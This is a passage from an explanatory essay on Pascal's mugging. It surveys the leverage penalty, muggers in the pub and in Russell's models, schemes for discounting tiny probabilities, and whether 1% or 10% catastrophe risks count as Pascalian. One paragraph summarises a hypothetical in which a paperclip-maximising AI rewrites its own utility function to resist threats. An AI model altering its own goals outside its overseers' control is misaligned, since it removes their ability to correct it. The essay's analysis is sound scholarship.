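The argument works by counting instances of control. If K people in a world of N each control the fate of X others, there are K × X such instances. Yudkowsky allows that perhaps ten separate occasions can each do much to settle a person's fate, and that perhaps ten people share the responsibility on each occasion. At most 100 people then control any one person's fate, so the world contains at most 100 × N instances of control, and K/N is at most 100/X. Before looking at any evidence, a person should therefore assign a probability of at most 100/X to controlling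 the fate of X people.

The size of the offer now cancels out. Leaving the factor of 100 aside, a promise to save N lives starts with a probability of one in N, so the expected number of lives saved is one whether the mugger promises to save a million or a googolplex. If he produces evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the expected number rises to about 1,000, whatever number he names. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* proposes a related prior that falls in proportion to the size of the promise and so limits what the victim can lose.

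The leverage penalty alone doesn't justify refusing, because one expected life for five dollars is still a bargain. Yudkowsky imagines a customer who haggles, asking for only a 500th of the lives in return for a penny. That makes the claim 500 times more probable, so she gets one expected life for a cent. The sum over all hypotheses also fails to converge, since saving X lives, X + 1 lives, X + 2 lives and so on would each add one expected life. Yudkowsky therefore keeps the older penalty for complexity and multiplies the two. The complexity penalty makes the mugger's story improbable because of its program length, and the leverage penalty stops him from offsetting this by promising to save more lives.

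Bostrom's mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal himself, so a rule that counts people does not apply to his offer. To cover it, the rule has to count moments of life, or what Yudkowsky calls causal nodes, the points in a network of causes and effects. Under that version, a given moment is unlikely to be the one on which 10¹⁸ days depend.

### Evidence that could never be enough

In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and his victim refuses because the prior probability is one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky to reveal a giant image of himself at a keyboard. The victim still refuses, because he is willing to believe that the man is a Matrix Lord but not that five dollars will save a googolplex people.

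Under this prior, nothing the victim could see or hear would justify believing the mugger. Yudkowsky estimates, on extremely generous assumptions, that a century of sight and hearing could supply a likelihood ratio of at most 10 to the power of 10²⁶, while believing the mugger would require about 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. Long before the evidence seemed that strong, a chance rearrangement of the victim's neurons would be a more likely explanation for it.

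The same rule would interfere with physics. Suppose a colleague shows a physicist a few simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. If the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, provided humanity doesn't destroy itself first. People alive now would then have enormous leverage, so the rule would require the physicist to reject the equations. This seems to me to count heavily against such a prior, because whether a theory about dark energy is true shouldn't depend on how many people might one day benefit from it.

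At the scale of the observable universe, evidence can overcome the penalty much more easily. Yudkowsky supposes, very roughly, that the galaxies within reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that their fate depends on the 10¹¹ or so humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is around 10⁻⁶⁸. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, and 2²²⁶ is about 10⁶⁸, so about 226 bits are enough, the same number needed to identify one particular sequence of 226 coin flips. Looking around a room provides that much evidence, if only people on the early Earth have such experiences. Being one of the perhaps 10,000 people who contribute a major amount to saving the future has a further probability of one in ten million, which takes about 23 more bits to overcome.

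The reply assumes that those experiences are what they seem. If 10²⁰ simulated people see the same room for every real person who does, a person's probable influence on the future shrinks accordingly. Yudkowsky argues that the penalty itself gives no reason to believe the simulations exist.

If the sky does tear open, a victim who updates in the ordinary way will pay. If that sight has a likelihood ratio of a billion, it raises the expected number of lives saved to a billion, even though the victim remains almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspiciously clever. If he really saw the sky open, he would rather conclude that his prior had been wrong and start again. Until then, he would not let the mugger use the imagined scene against him.

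Yudkowsky admits that this is incoherent. Suppose someone thinks she has one chance in 10²⁰ of seeing such a sky, and knows that if she saw it she would give the mugger's story a credence of 1%. Her present credence in the story must then be at least 10⁻²², which is far too high to justify refusing. Yudkowsky's defence is that a mind with limited computing power cannot see all the consequences of its beliefs, just as a mathematician may give a theorem 50% until someone shows her the lemma that proves it. But this defence does not cover a person who has already thought the scene through, because she already knows the relevant consequence. Yudkowsky called the proposal weak and the problem wide open.

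### Refusing as a policy

Someone who pays one mugger may soon meet others. A reader of *Pascal's Mugging* argued that if he took such threats seriously, anyone could control him with a few baseless claims and a large enough number, and that people would find this out. Refusing for this reason makes sense against ordinary blackmail, because there is little point in threatening people who are known never to pay.

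A policy of refusal works less well for someone who values lives without limit. If paying once attracted a million more muggers at five dollars each, the total cost would be five million dollars, which is negligible compared with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, and paying each new mugger would also seem worthwhile. The policy can outweigh stakes of that size only if it affects stakes of that size. It might do so if beings with real magic powers threaten only those who pay, since refusing would then prevent the threats. It does not help if the mugger would carry out the threat anyway, if he is offering a rescue that will not otherwise happen, or if there is no mugger to deter, as with an asteroid.

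*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers a more drastic form of refusal. An artificial intelligence that wants only to maximise paperclips meets an agent who claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate all paperclips unless the AI hands over some resources. A probability of 10⁻¹² could be enough to make the AI give in. It might therefore alter its own utility function so that giving in no longer maximises utility. This is also a gamble by the standard of its original goal, because the paperclips will be lost if the threat is real and the agent carries it out even against those who cannot be swayed. The change serves the original goal only if it deters enough threats.

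The other strategic answer is the old objection that opposite possibilities cancel, which fails if their probabilities differ even slightly. Suppose paying has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ people, and a chance of killing them that is smaller by one part in a million. The difference is 10⁻³⁶, so paying still saves 10⁶⁴ lives in expectation. Yudkowsky adds that even if the two chances were equal beforehand, hearing the mugger say "save" would make them unequal, because he is not exactly as likely to say it when he means to kill as when he means to save.

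The argument that opposite possibilities cancel out is more convincing when nobody has said anything. Another reader pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might conceivably cause vast suffering in some world outside our own, but might equally prevent it, and nothing connects the keys to one result rather than the other.

### Balfour's mugger in the pub

All these answers work better against Matrix Lords than against a mugger whose story relies on the ordinary universe. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint of beer. The stranger says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and that the brewery, which also develops vaccines, needs another £2 to keep its electricity on. The descendant gives the plague a credence of one in a billion and, if that part is true, gives the rest one in a million, so his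 credence in the whole story is one in a quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁵.

The mugger cites reading he has brought with him to argue that Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. With a billion people alive at a time, about 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) people could still live, so buying the pint saves ten expected lives. Pascal objects that humanity will probably go extinct later anyway, and puts the chance at 99%. That reduces the figure to 0.1 lives, or 2,000 days at 20,000 days per life. The mugger mistakenly says 200 days, which understates his case, but Pascal buys the drink anyway.

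Pascal can justify keeping his £2 by putting a ceiling on value, but the ceiling has to be low. If the pint he could buy is worth a day of life to him, then at a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ the ceiling must be under 50 billion lives, about half the number of people who have ever lived. Allowing for later extinction raises it to five trillion, still a tiny part of the future the mugger describes. To refuse on these grounds, Pascal would have to accept the substantial moral claim that most of those 10¹⁶ lives add almost no value.

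The leverage penalty barely applies. For 10¹⁶ lives it allows a prior of up to 10⁻¹⁴, and Pascal's credence is already lower. He also has excellent evidence that he is alive now, early in human history, which removes most of the penalty. The remaining penalty is the chance of being one of 100 decisive people among the eight billion alive today, roughly one in 100 million. If Pascal uses that in place of his one in a million for the brewery, the pint is still worth about 20 days of life after the allowance for extinction.

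*Pascal's Muggle* suggests a better reply. If the future really is that large and depends on people alive now, there should be better ways to affect it than acting on a stranger's story, and Pascal should compare buying the pint with the best of them. He can then refuse the mugger, but only in order to spend his £2 on some other attempt to prevent extinction.

Distrusting strangers doesn't help Pascal much, because Balfour's mugger goes on to explain that the problem arises even without a mugger. Driving to one of two shops would take Pascal past an important diplomatic building, where he might collide with an envoy who is about to secure a treaty that reduces the risk of nuclear war. The mugger concludes that he should use the other shop. Pascal replies that the shop near the building has calming blue packaging, while the other's is a fierce orange, so his custom might help keep the blue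 shop open until some future leader shops there and avoids a rash decision. He argues that such stories must balance. The mugger answers that they need not balance exactly, and that Pascal must spend his life looking for the difference, even if it someday requires him to commit murder.

The cancelling answer is easier to defend here than it was against 3↑↑↑↑3. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a difference of 10⁻²⁴ in the probability of extinction is worth about 17 seconds of one life, which Pascal can reasonably ignore. But a difference of 10⁻²⁰ is worth two days, which he can't, and he has no way to tell how large the difference is or which shop it favours. Treating the two shops as equal may be a sensible way to cope with this ignorance, but it does not follow from maximising expected value.

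### Russell's mugger, who asks first

Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues Bostrom's story after the robbery. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him about a gang that preys on people who maximise expected utility. They ask the victim what he values and how likely he thinks they are to be honest, then set the offer accordingly. Pascal is delighted to hear that he may meet more of them. He is willing to commit to a plan in advance, but the plan with the highest expected utility is to accept whenever the probability he assigns to the mugger's honesty, multiplied by the number of days promised, exceeds the value of the wallet. Committing early doesn't help, because he judges the plan by the same calculation he would use for a single offer.

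Arnauld then asks whether Pascal might misjudge the probability. In his first model, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can only guess which kind he has met. The average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The mugger offers what Pascal will think is a 50% profit.

| Pascal's guess | Days offered | Expected value when he plans ahead |
|---|---|---|
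| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.75 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | About 7,500 |

The wallet is worth 1, so Pascal should plan to refuse the mugger who seems more honest and pay the one who seems less honest. This is odd, but it makes sense within the model because a very low guess is more likely to be too low, and the mugger has raised the offer to match it. Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and use the average, but then he should accept any offer large enough to be worth taking at that average.

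The second model assumes that Pascal's errors are in orders of magnitude, so he is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. Such errors raise his estimates on average, since the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is nearly four times the middle figure. Pascal expects the true probability to be around 10⁻¹⁶, give or take two orders of magnitude, and his errors have a spread of three orders of magnitude. Russell calculates that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225. He would then refuse an offer that appears to return a hundredfold, but not one that appears to return a thousandfold.

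That figure appears to contain an error. On Russell's assumptions, the logarithm of the true probability then has a mean of about −14.8 and a variance of about 2.8. Mistakenly using the reciprocal of the variance reproduces the factor of 225. Using the variance itself gives an expected probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², so Pascal should slightly raise his estimate and pay. Russell's broader conclusion still holds, and is if anything stronger, because a correction for this kind of error is always finite and a large enough offer still succeeds.

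A ceiling on value stops this mugger once Pascal's probability is low enough, because no offer can then be large enough to make up for it. The leverage penalty stops him from choosing an offer to match Pascal's estimate, because the probability falls as the promise grows. But Pascal must be certain of the penalty. If he gives even a one-in-a-billion chance to a rival view on which the probability stays fixed as the promise grows, the mugger can raise the offer until that view dominates the calculation. Someone who is unsure whether value has a ceiling faces the same difficulty if she averages over the possibilities.

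## May very small probabilities be ignored?

A more direct way to refuse the mugger is to ignore very small probabilities. Under Nicolausian discounting, one treats every probability below some threshold as zero before calculating expected values, however high the stakes. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, named the idea after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the St. Petersburg game and wrote in 1714 that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

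Monton thinks rational people have to ignore very small probabilities, because in cases like the mugging anyone who maximises expected utility will very probably end up poor and near death for no reason. The philosopher Nicholas Smith (2014) defends the weaker view that people may ignore such probabilities but don't have to.

### Where to put the threshold

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) reports three proposals. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each to the St. Petersburg game, in which every possible length adds one dollar to the expected value. Ignoring the lengths that are too improbable leaves a modest expected value.

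| Proposed by | Threshold | Reason | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A man of 56 has this chance of dying today and doesn't worry about it | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The chance of dying within a day is this much higher at 47 than at 37, and nobody loses sleep over the difference | $17 |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | It is roughly the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row | $50 |

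The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon took his figure from his own mortality tables. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010), in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, explain that he called this level of confidence "moral certainty", meaning enough certainty to act on. He also had a child play the St. Petersburg game 2,048 times, with prizes starting at one écu, and the average prize was just under five écus.

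None of these reasons determines exactly where the threshold should be. Hey and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who saw no good theoretical reason to choose 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻¹⁰. Monton accepts that the threshold is subjective within reason, and Nicholas Smith lets it vary with the situation.

Monton's threshold lets Bostrom's Pascal, who gave his mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion, ignore the offer, but not Balfour's Pascal, who bought the pint at one in a quadrillion. Buffon's threshold lets both ignore their offers, but it also covers risks that sensible people try to reduce. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who exclude a possibility become indifferent between a small risk of it and a much smaller one. A surgeon who applied Buffon's threshold could see no reason to prefer an anaesthetic that kills one patient in 20 million to one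 that kills one in 20,000.

A threshold also doesn't prevent recklessness about probabilities just above it. If value has no upper limit, then for any sure finite good, a follower of Monton must still prefer a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of some vast payoff. This is almost as absurd as having the same preference when the chance is slightly smaller. Kosonen grants that a vague threshold might reduce the problem slightly.

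### Splitting one risk into many

Whether a probability falls below the threshold depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose a dam has a 10% chance of failing this year. The chance that it fails in any particular minute is about 1 in 5 million. Someone who applies Buffon's threshold minute by minute can ignore every possible failure and conclude that the dam is safe.

Kosonen considers a repair that treats two outcomes as one if the person doesn't prefer either to the other. This groups a dam failure at 3:01 with one at 3:02, since nobody minds which happens, but it doesn't work for a dartboard on which every point pays a slightly different amount. The chance of hitting any exact point is zero, so ignoring very small probabilities would mean ignoring every possible result, even though the throw is worth something.

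Ignoring outcomes can also make a worse option look better. In this example from Kosonen, the threshold is 3%.

| | 49% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance | 49% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Ticket B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Ignoring small probabilities can lead someone to choose the worse of two lottery tickets. Ticket A has a 50% chance of paying $10 and a 1% chance of paying $100. Ticket B has a 49% chance of paying $10 and a 2% chance of paying $100, and on any given draw it pays at least as much as A. Someone who ignores any prize with less than a 3% chance removes the $100 prize from both tickets and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. A then has a 50/99 chance of $10, worth $5.05, and B has a 49/98 chance, worth $5.00, so she picks A.

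She might instead ignore improbable events, grouping together any events that make no difference to the two options she is comparing. This gives the right answer for the two tickets but makes her preferences circular. Suppose the threshold is 2% and a machine draws a number from 1 to 100. Ticket A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2, otherwise nothing. Ticket B always pays $10. Ticket C pays $1,000 on a 1, otherwise $1.

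- A beats B. Drawing a 1 or a 2 has the same results for both tickets, so it counts as a single event with a probability of 2%. A is worth $20.
- B beats C. Only a 1 makes a difference, and at 1% she ignores it. That leaves $10 against $1.
- C beats A. A 1 and a 2 now have different results, so she treats them as two events of 1% each and ignores both. That leaves $1 against nothing.

### Cutting off the tails

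The most promising repair is tail discounting, which means ordering an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, removing probability equal to the threshold from each end, and taking the expected value of the rest. Splitting the dam's failure into many unlikely outcomes no longer causes it to be ignored, because those outcomes sit together at the bad end and their probabilities add up to 10%. In the 3% example, the two tickets tie at about $5.11, and ordinary expected value can break the tie in favour of B.

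One flaw is that tail discounting depends on how good the final outcome is, not on how much the mugger adds. If someone already thinks they have a 1% chance of reaching heaven, and heaven is as good as anything the mugger promises, then the mugger's offer no longer falls in the tail. Kosonen describes a version that avoids this problem by measuring gains and losses against what would happen if one did nothing.

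Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that no procedure of this kind can succeed. Some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, none of which one should ignore, so a discounter needs a way to tell them apart from muggings. Cibinel argues that any such procedure, even one whose threshold varies with the context, either gives verdicts as fanatical as those of expected value theory or leads to circular preferences, as with the three tickets.

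Tail discounting can become fanatical. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, a chance of exactly 1 in 10,000 of saving a billion lives counts for nothing, because the discount removes all of it. But a chance of 1.01 in 10,000 leaves one in a million after the discount, so it counts for about 1,000 lives. With a large enough prize, that remaining one in a million would outweigh any sure good.

Kosonen adds a difficulty that arises when one gamble contains another. Suppose the threshold is 1%. Nobody would take an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1 million if they could decline. Now suppose a person has a 98% chance of receiving $1 and is offered this bet only in the other 2% of cases. If she plans to take the bet, she has a 99% chance of gaining $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Tail discounting removes the loss, so the plan is worth $1. If she plans to decline, she has a 98% chance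 of gaining $1 and a 2% chance of getting nothing, which tail discounting values at about 99 cents. She therefore prefers the plan to take the bet, and would do so however large the loss.

Somebody could exploit an agent who reasons this way. She knows she will decline the bet if it comes up, so her real prospects are worth 99 cents to her. She will pay a small fee to give up the option of declining, even though she could have had the same gamble for free by taking the bet when it came up. She could avoid the fee by resolving in advance to take the bet and sticking to that, but then she might have to risk $1 million for a dollar. Kosonen finds that untenable and concludes that discounting is a doubtful theory of rational choice.

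### Ignored risks add up

Even a perfect way of describing outcomes wouldn't help with risks that add up across people. Kosonen imagines someone firing a gun into the air at a celebration attended by 10,000 people. Each person enjoys a moment of excitement and has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being hit by the falling bullet. Buffon's threshold ignores a risk that small, so the shot counts as good for every one of them, even though there is a 50% chance that it hits somebody.

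The same can happen with precautions. In one example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and 100,000 defence systems could each try to stop it at a small cost to the operator. Each system independently has a 1 in 20,000 chance of success, so if all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But if every operator ignores a chance that small, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

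The operators could instead ask whether the whole group has a reasonable chance of success. But then what each should do depends on how many others there are. A lone operator should leave her system switched off, while one with thousands of distant colleagues should fire, even though her own system is no more accurate. Kosonen notes that discounting creates this dependence even when the attempts are statistically independent.

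Risks also build up over time. Buffon's man of 56 may be right not to worry about dying today, but ten years at the same daily rate give him about a 31% chance of dying, so he should make a will. Nicholas Smith and Monton respond to such cases by saying that we should judge relevantly similar choices together. That seems right, but the threshold then excludes far fewer risks, because almost any probability will exceed it if we group enough choices.

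### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, arrives at something like a threshold for ignoring small probabilities without stipulating one. He proposes that a rational person must reject stochastically dominated options and may choose freely among the rest. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads dominates one that pays $5 if it lands tails, even though the second ticket does better on tails.

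Considered alone, neither saving one life for certain nor a 1% chance of saving 1,000 dominates the other. Uncertainty about how much value the world already contains can change that, as in Wilkinson's argument about the distant past. But Wilkinson widened the uncertainty to suit longer odds. If the uncertainty stays fixed, it can no longer change the result once the odds are long enough.

To see where the limit falls, suppose the background value is measured in lives and the best estimate of it is wrong by 1,000 lives on average. The probability curve peaks at the best estimate and halves for every 693 lives on either side. The table shows how many percentage points each act adds to the chance that the world's total reaches a given level.

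| Level to reach | Save 1 life for certain | 1% chance of saving 1,000 | One-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 below the best estimate | 0.018 | 0.116 | 0.00002 |
| The best estimate | 0.050 | 0.316 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 above the best estimate | 0.018 | 0.316 | 0.00008 |

The 1% gamble now does better than the sure act at these levels and at every other, so it dominates.

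The one-in-a-million gamble has by far the highest expected value of the three, but it doesn't dominate the sure act. It does better only at levels more than about 6,200 lives above the best estimate. Raising the prize wouldn't help, because the gamble would still fail 999,999 times in a million. With this curve, a gamble must have a probability of at least about 1 in 1,000 (one life divided by the average error of 1,000 lives) to dominate saving one life for certain. If the average error were about a million lives, a one-in-a-million gamble could dominate too.

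The threshold therefore depends on the spread of a person's uncertainty about the background, compared with the value of the safe option. Tarsney has suggested roughly one in a billion for practical purposes. Against the same background, a safe act that did 1,000 times as much good would raise the threshold to about one in a million. His main concern is the argument that people must give up enormous benefits now for a chance of perhaps 10⁻³⁰ of an astronomical payoff. He thinks they are free to take or refuse such a gamble.

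This seems a better account of the mugging than a fixed threshold, because it explains why the limit lies where it does and never favours a dominated option. But it provides no guidance below that limit, and above it people may have to take gambles with probabilities of one in 100 million, which many will still consider Pascalian. It also doesn't help someone who cares only about the difference she makes, because her calculation leaves out the value already in the world.

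### Improbable or outlandish?

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, doubts that people walk away from the mugger because of the low probability. He compares two requests for pocket change. In Mugger, a shifty man promises to cast a spell that will prevent a quadrillion deaths in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He would walk away from the shifty man without a second thought, but he would accept the warlord's offer and thinks any minimally considerate person would.

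He argues that the cases differ in how much they would change our picture of the world. Ten heads in a row are improbable, but an ordinary coin can produce them. Snow in Los Angeles needs only an unusual cold snap, whereas a working spell would contradict physics as we know it.

Making this precise is harder. Kaczmarek first tries scoring each possibility by its distance from one's model of the world, averaging the scores over all the models one takes seriously, and ignoring anything that scores above 100. Suppose two rival theories have a credence of 49% each, a third has 2%, and each predicts a different event. The two main theories put each other's event at a distance of 200 and the third theory's event at 100. Their own events then average about 102, while the third theory's event averages about 98. The rule therefore lets a person ignore both of the likely events and treat the event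 with 2% support as certain.

He therefore reintroduces probability, calling an event outlandish if it happens only on models that together receive a tiny share of one's credence. A person may ignore outlandish events but not improbable ones that fit a model she finds credible. If, according to respectable physics, a device in her garage has even odds of destroying the world, she can't ignore that possibility, however strange it sounds.

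Splitting has no effect on this rule, since snow at exactly 6:14 is no more outlandish than snow at dawn. The rule still allows violations of dominance, because someone offered two equally unlikely outlandish bets, one with double the prize, could ignore only the larger prize and pick the worse bet. Kaczmarek notes that this can't happen if people must always ignore outlandish prizes, though he leans towards letting them gamble. The rule also leaves open how small a share of credence counts as tiny, so it still needs a threshold, but for models instead of events.

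Kaczmarek expects any mugger who keeps raising the offer to end up claiming something fantastic. That is true of promises about quadrillions of people in other dimensions, but less clear for Balfour's mugger in the pub. The 10¹⁶ future lives in that case require only a habitable Earth, and the mugger's story about a plague and an electricity bill breaks no law of nature.

Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, defends a related rule that does better with such stories. He ranks possibilities by their abnormality, which is how much more explanation they would need than their absence, given one's evidence. Let N be the claim that nothing above a chosen level of abnormality happens. The value of an act A is then the sum, over all states of the world S, of

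Pr(S | N) × u(A, S),

where Pr(S | N) is the probability of S if N is true, and u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S. People may choose by this sum or by ordinary expected utility. The rule lets Balfour's shopper ignore the envoy and the nuclear war, because such a chain of events would need a great deal of explaining.

The philosophers Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson object that the rule lets people ignore severe dangers, such as high levels of radioactive radon gas in building materials. Smith replies that whether such a danger can be ignored depends on the evidence. If we know only that levels are low on average, a high reading in one batch would need no special explanation, so we can't ignore the possibility. If the batch had passed a thorough test, perhaps we could. A low frequency alone is therefore not enough to dismiss a risk. Smith also cites the shopper's case as a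 counterexample to the objection that extreme outcomes should always count.

Kaczmarek thinks Smith's rule would let people turn down Moonshot, presumably because snow in Los Angeles would call for an explanation. Another worry is that the formal rule lets people ignore a possibility with a probability of 1% or more if it is abnormal enough, because Smith treats abnormality and probability as separate measures. Other critics object that risks add up while abnormality does not. Smith (2026) argues in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* that reinterpreting the theory can partly answer this objection.

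### Once in a lifetime

A common defence of expected value is that it works in the long run. Over enough independent gambles, a person's average gain will almost certainly be close to the expected value of each one. The writer Kaj Sotala takes this as a guide, and suggests that one may ignore a probability if one would expect the event to happen less than once in one's lifetime. Someone who faces a certain kind of gamble ten times a year for 60 years faces it 600 times, so her threshold is 1 in 600.

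This explains why it can be reasonable to ignore the mugger, whose offer will almost certainly never pay out however often he makes it. It is harder to see why only the gambles in a single lifetime should count when the benefits go to others. If 10,000 donors each take a one-in-a-million gamble 600 times, it should pay off about six times in total, and later generations can keep taking it. One could count the gambles of everybody who will ever live, but then the threshold for ignoring a probability depends on how many people that is, and perhaps on whether there are other universes.

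The criterion works worst for disasters, where even one occurrence may be too many. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year has an expected count of 0.6 over 60 years, so Sotala's rule, taken literally, would allow a person to ignore it, even though the chance of it happening at least once in that time is about 45%. She could instead ignore only events with an expected count far below one, but she would then be choosing her own level of caution, much as Buffon did.

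### The distance to 1%

Sotala's threshold can rise above 1% because it depends on how often a gamble recurs, while Kaczmarek and Martin Smith don't give a numerical probability. The other four thresholds are far below 1%, which is 100 times Buffon's, about 1,450 times Condorcet's, 10 million times Tarsney's rough figure and 20 trillion times Monton's. Calling a 5% chance of catastrophe negligible would require a different argument, because 5% is 500 times even Buffon's threshold, the highest of these four.

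## Is a 1% or 10% chance of catastrophe a Pascal's mugging?

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard was trying to convince Enrico Fermi that a nuclear chain reaction, and so an atomic bomb, might be possible. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard and his friend Isidor Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, which might make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and his doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying, he would get excited.

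*Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the exchange from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Yudkowsky thinks the mistake was Fermi's estimate of ten per cent, although the exchange looks like a success for multiplying a low probability by high stakes. He argues that nothing in the physics of the day made a chain reaction improbable, and that finding it impossible would have meant discovering some new physical fact. The lack of an experiment proved little, because nobody would have expected one yet even if chain reactions were possible. He suspects that Fermi was playing the sceptic and made the number up. If Fermi had foreseen Rabi's reply, he could have avoided it by saying one per cent, or one in 10,000.

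The charge against Fermi is weaker than Yudkowsky makes it sound. Rhodes quotes Fermi's collaborator Herbert Anderson, who wrote that nothing known at the time guaranteed that fission would emit neutrons, so someone had to look for them and count them. Uranium ore does not explode by itself, and the reaction turned out to depend on a rare isotope. The outcome doesn't prove that 10% was too low either, since about one in ten events correctly given a 10% probability will happen. But the suspicion about Fermi's motives is a problem for any discounting threshold, because if people may ignore probabilities below it, anyone who would rather not act has a reason to estimate low.

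Rabi's reply doesn't depend on who was right about the physics. A 10% chance of danger already deserved attention, and a higher figure would only have strengthened his point.

### Large stakes don't make the odds small

Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, complained that people dismissed any argument with a large payoff by comparing it to Pascal's wager. His main example was cryonics, the practice of freezing people when they die in the hope that later medicine can revive them. When an advocate mentions the possibility of a thousand extra years of life, the listener says that this sounds like Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky parodies the reasoning: the payoff is large, so the argument would work even if the probability were tiny, so the probability is tiny, so there is no point thinking about it. The mistake is to infer that the probability is tiny from the fact that the argument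 would work if it were.

He thinks the original wager fails because the God it describes has a tiny probability and equally improbable rival gods would reward the opposite behaviour, not because the promised reward is so large. When people kept missing this point, he typed it three times in capitals, in a comment now headed *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*.

A reader of the 2013 post estimated the chance that cryonics would work at a little under 5%. The estimate multiplied four probabilities: at least 95% that preserving the information in a brain preserves the mind, 80% that freezing preserves that information, 30% that later technology can recover it, and 20% that someone keeps the body frozen and then bothers to revive it. On that basis the reader signed up at $20 a month, but would have waited to become much richer if the price had been ten times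 as high. A second reader pointed out that a person also has to die in a way that allows a good freezing, and found that more than half of deaths in his own age group were too sudden or destructive, which would lower the estimate to about 2%. Others thought freezing was far less than 80% likely to preserve the information.

All of these numbers could be badly wrong, but the readers could argue about them using mortality tables and neurobiology, and both the price and the probability affected the decision. There is little evidence of that kind for judging the claims of a man who says he comes from the Seventh Dimension.

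### The lines people draw in practice

Yudkowsky opens his post on Fermi with the practical rule that anyone who plans their life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail. He does not say there at what probability the rule stops applying. A reader summed up his position as treating 10% and 1% as ordinary probabilities and 1 in 10,000 as effectively Pascalian.

The writer of another comment under the post is usually willing to ignore a one-off probability of 0.1%, but considers 10% "much too high to drop from a major strategic calculation". The writer would still be uncomfortable building a life around a 10% chance. This is probably Yudkowsky, because the comment mentions continuing to work on "friendly AI" (artificial intelligence designed to be safe for humanity), which he was working on at the time.

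Yudkowsky later told a critic of his capitalised comment that he doesn't take on long-term projects with a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, though he sometimes avoids dangers that unlikely. He was discussing a talk that multiplied four probabilities: 80% that AI is eventually built, 80% that it kills everyone if it has no safeguards, 40% that people manage the safeguards, and 30% that current work is the reason they do. The talk gave the product as 7%. Yudkowsky disputed several of these probabilities but said that a 7% chance of a large payoff is a perfectly good reason to act, and that people start internet companies on such odds.

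*Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* also puts the line at about 1 in 10,000, but uses it to caution readers against dismissing any larger risk as a mugging. It argues that if people could ignore 10% risks, Russian roulette would be fine as long as the gun had more than ten chambers. It also observes that people tend to bring up Pascal only when a conclusion would require them to change how they live. For example, hardly anyone calls it a Pascal's wager to worry that the war in Ukraine might turn nuclear.

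These are habits of thought that nobody derives from a theory, and they apply to different things. It can make sense to take a small precaution against a 1 in 2,000 danger and to refuse a career with a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, because the career is a much bigger commitment. But none of the figures would allow a person to ignore a 1% chance of catastrophe.

### Acting on one in a million

Lewis (2022), in *Most Small Probabilities Aren't Pascalian*, sets a much lower threshold for calling a probability Pascalian. He had heard people say that they put the chance of some catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, or a bit under 1%, and that working on it would therefore mean falling for Pascal's wager. He answers that societies routinely spend money and effort on risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, and consider it prudent.

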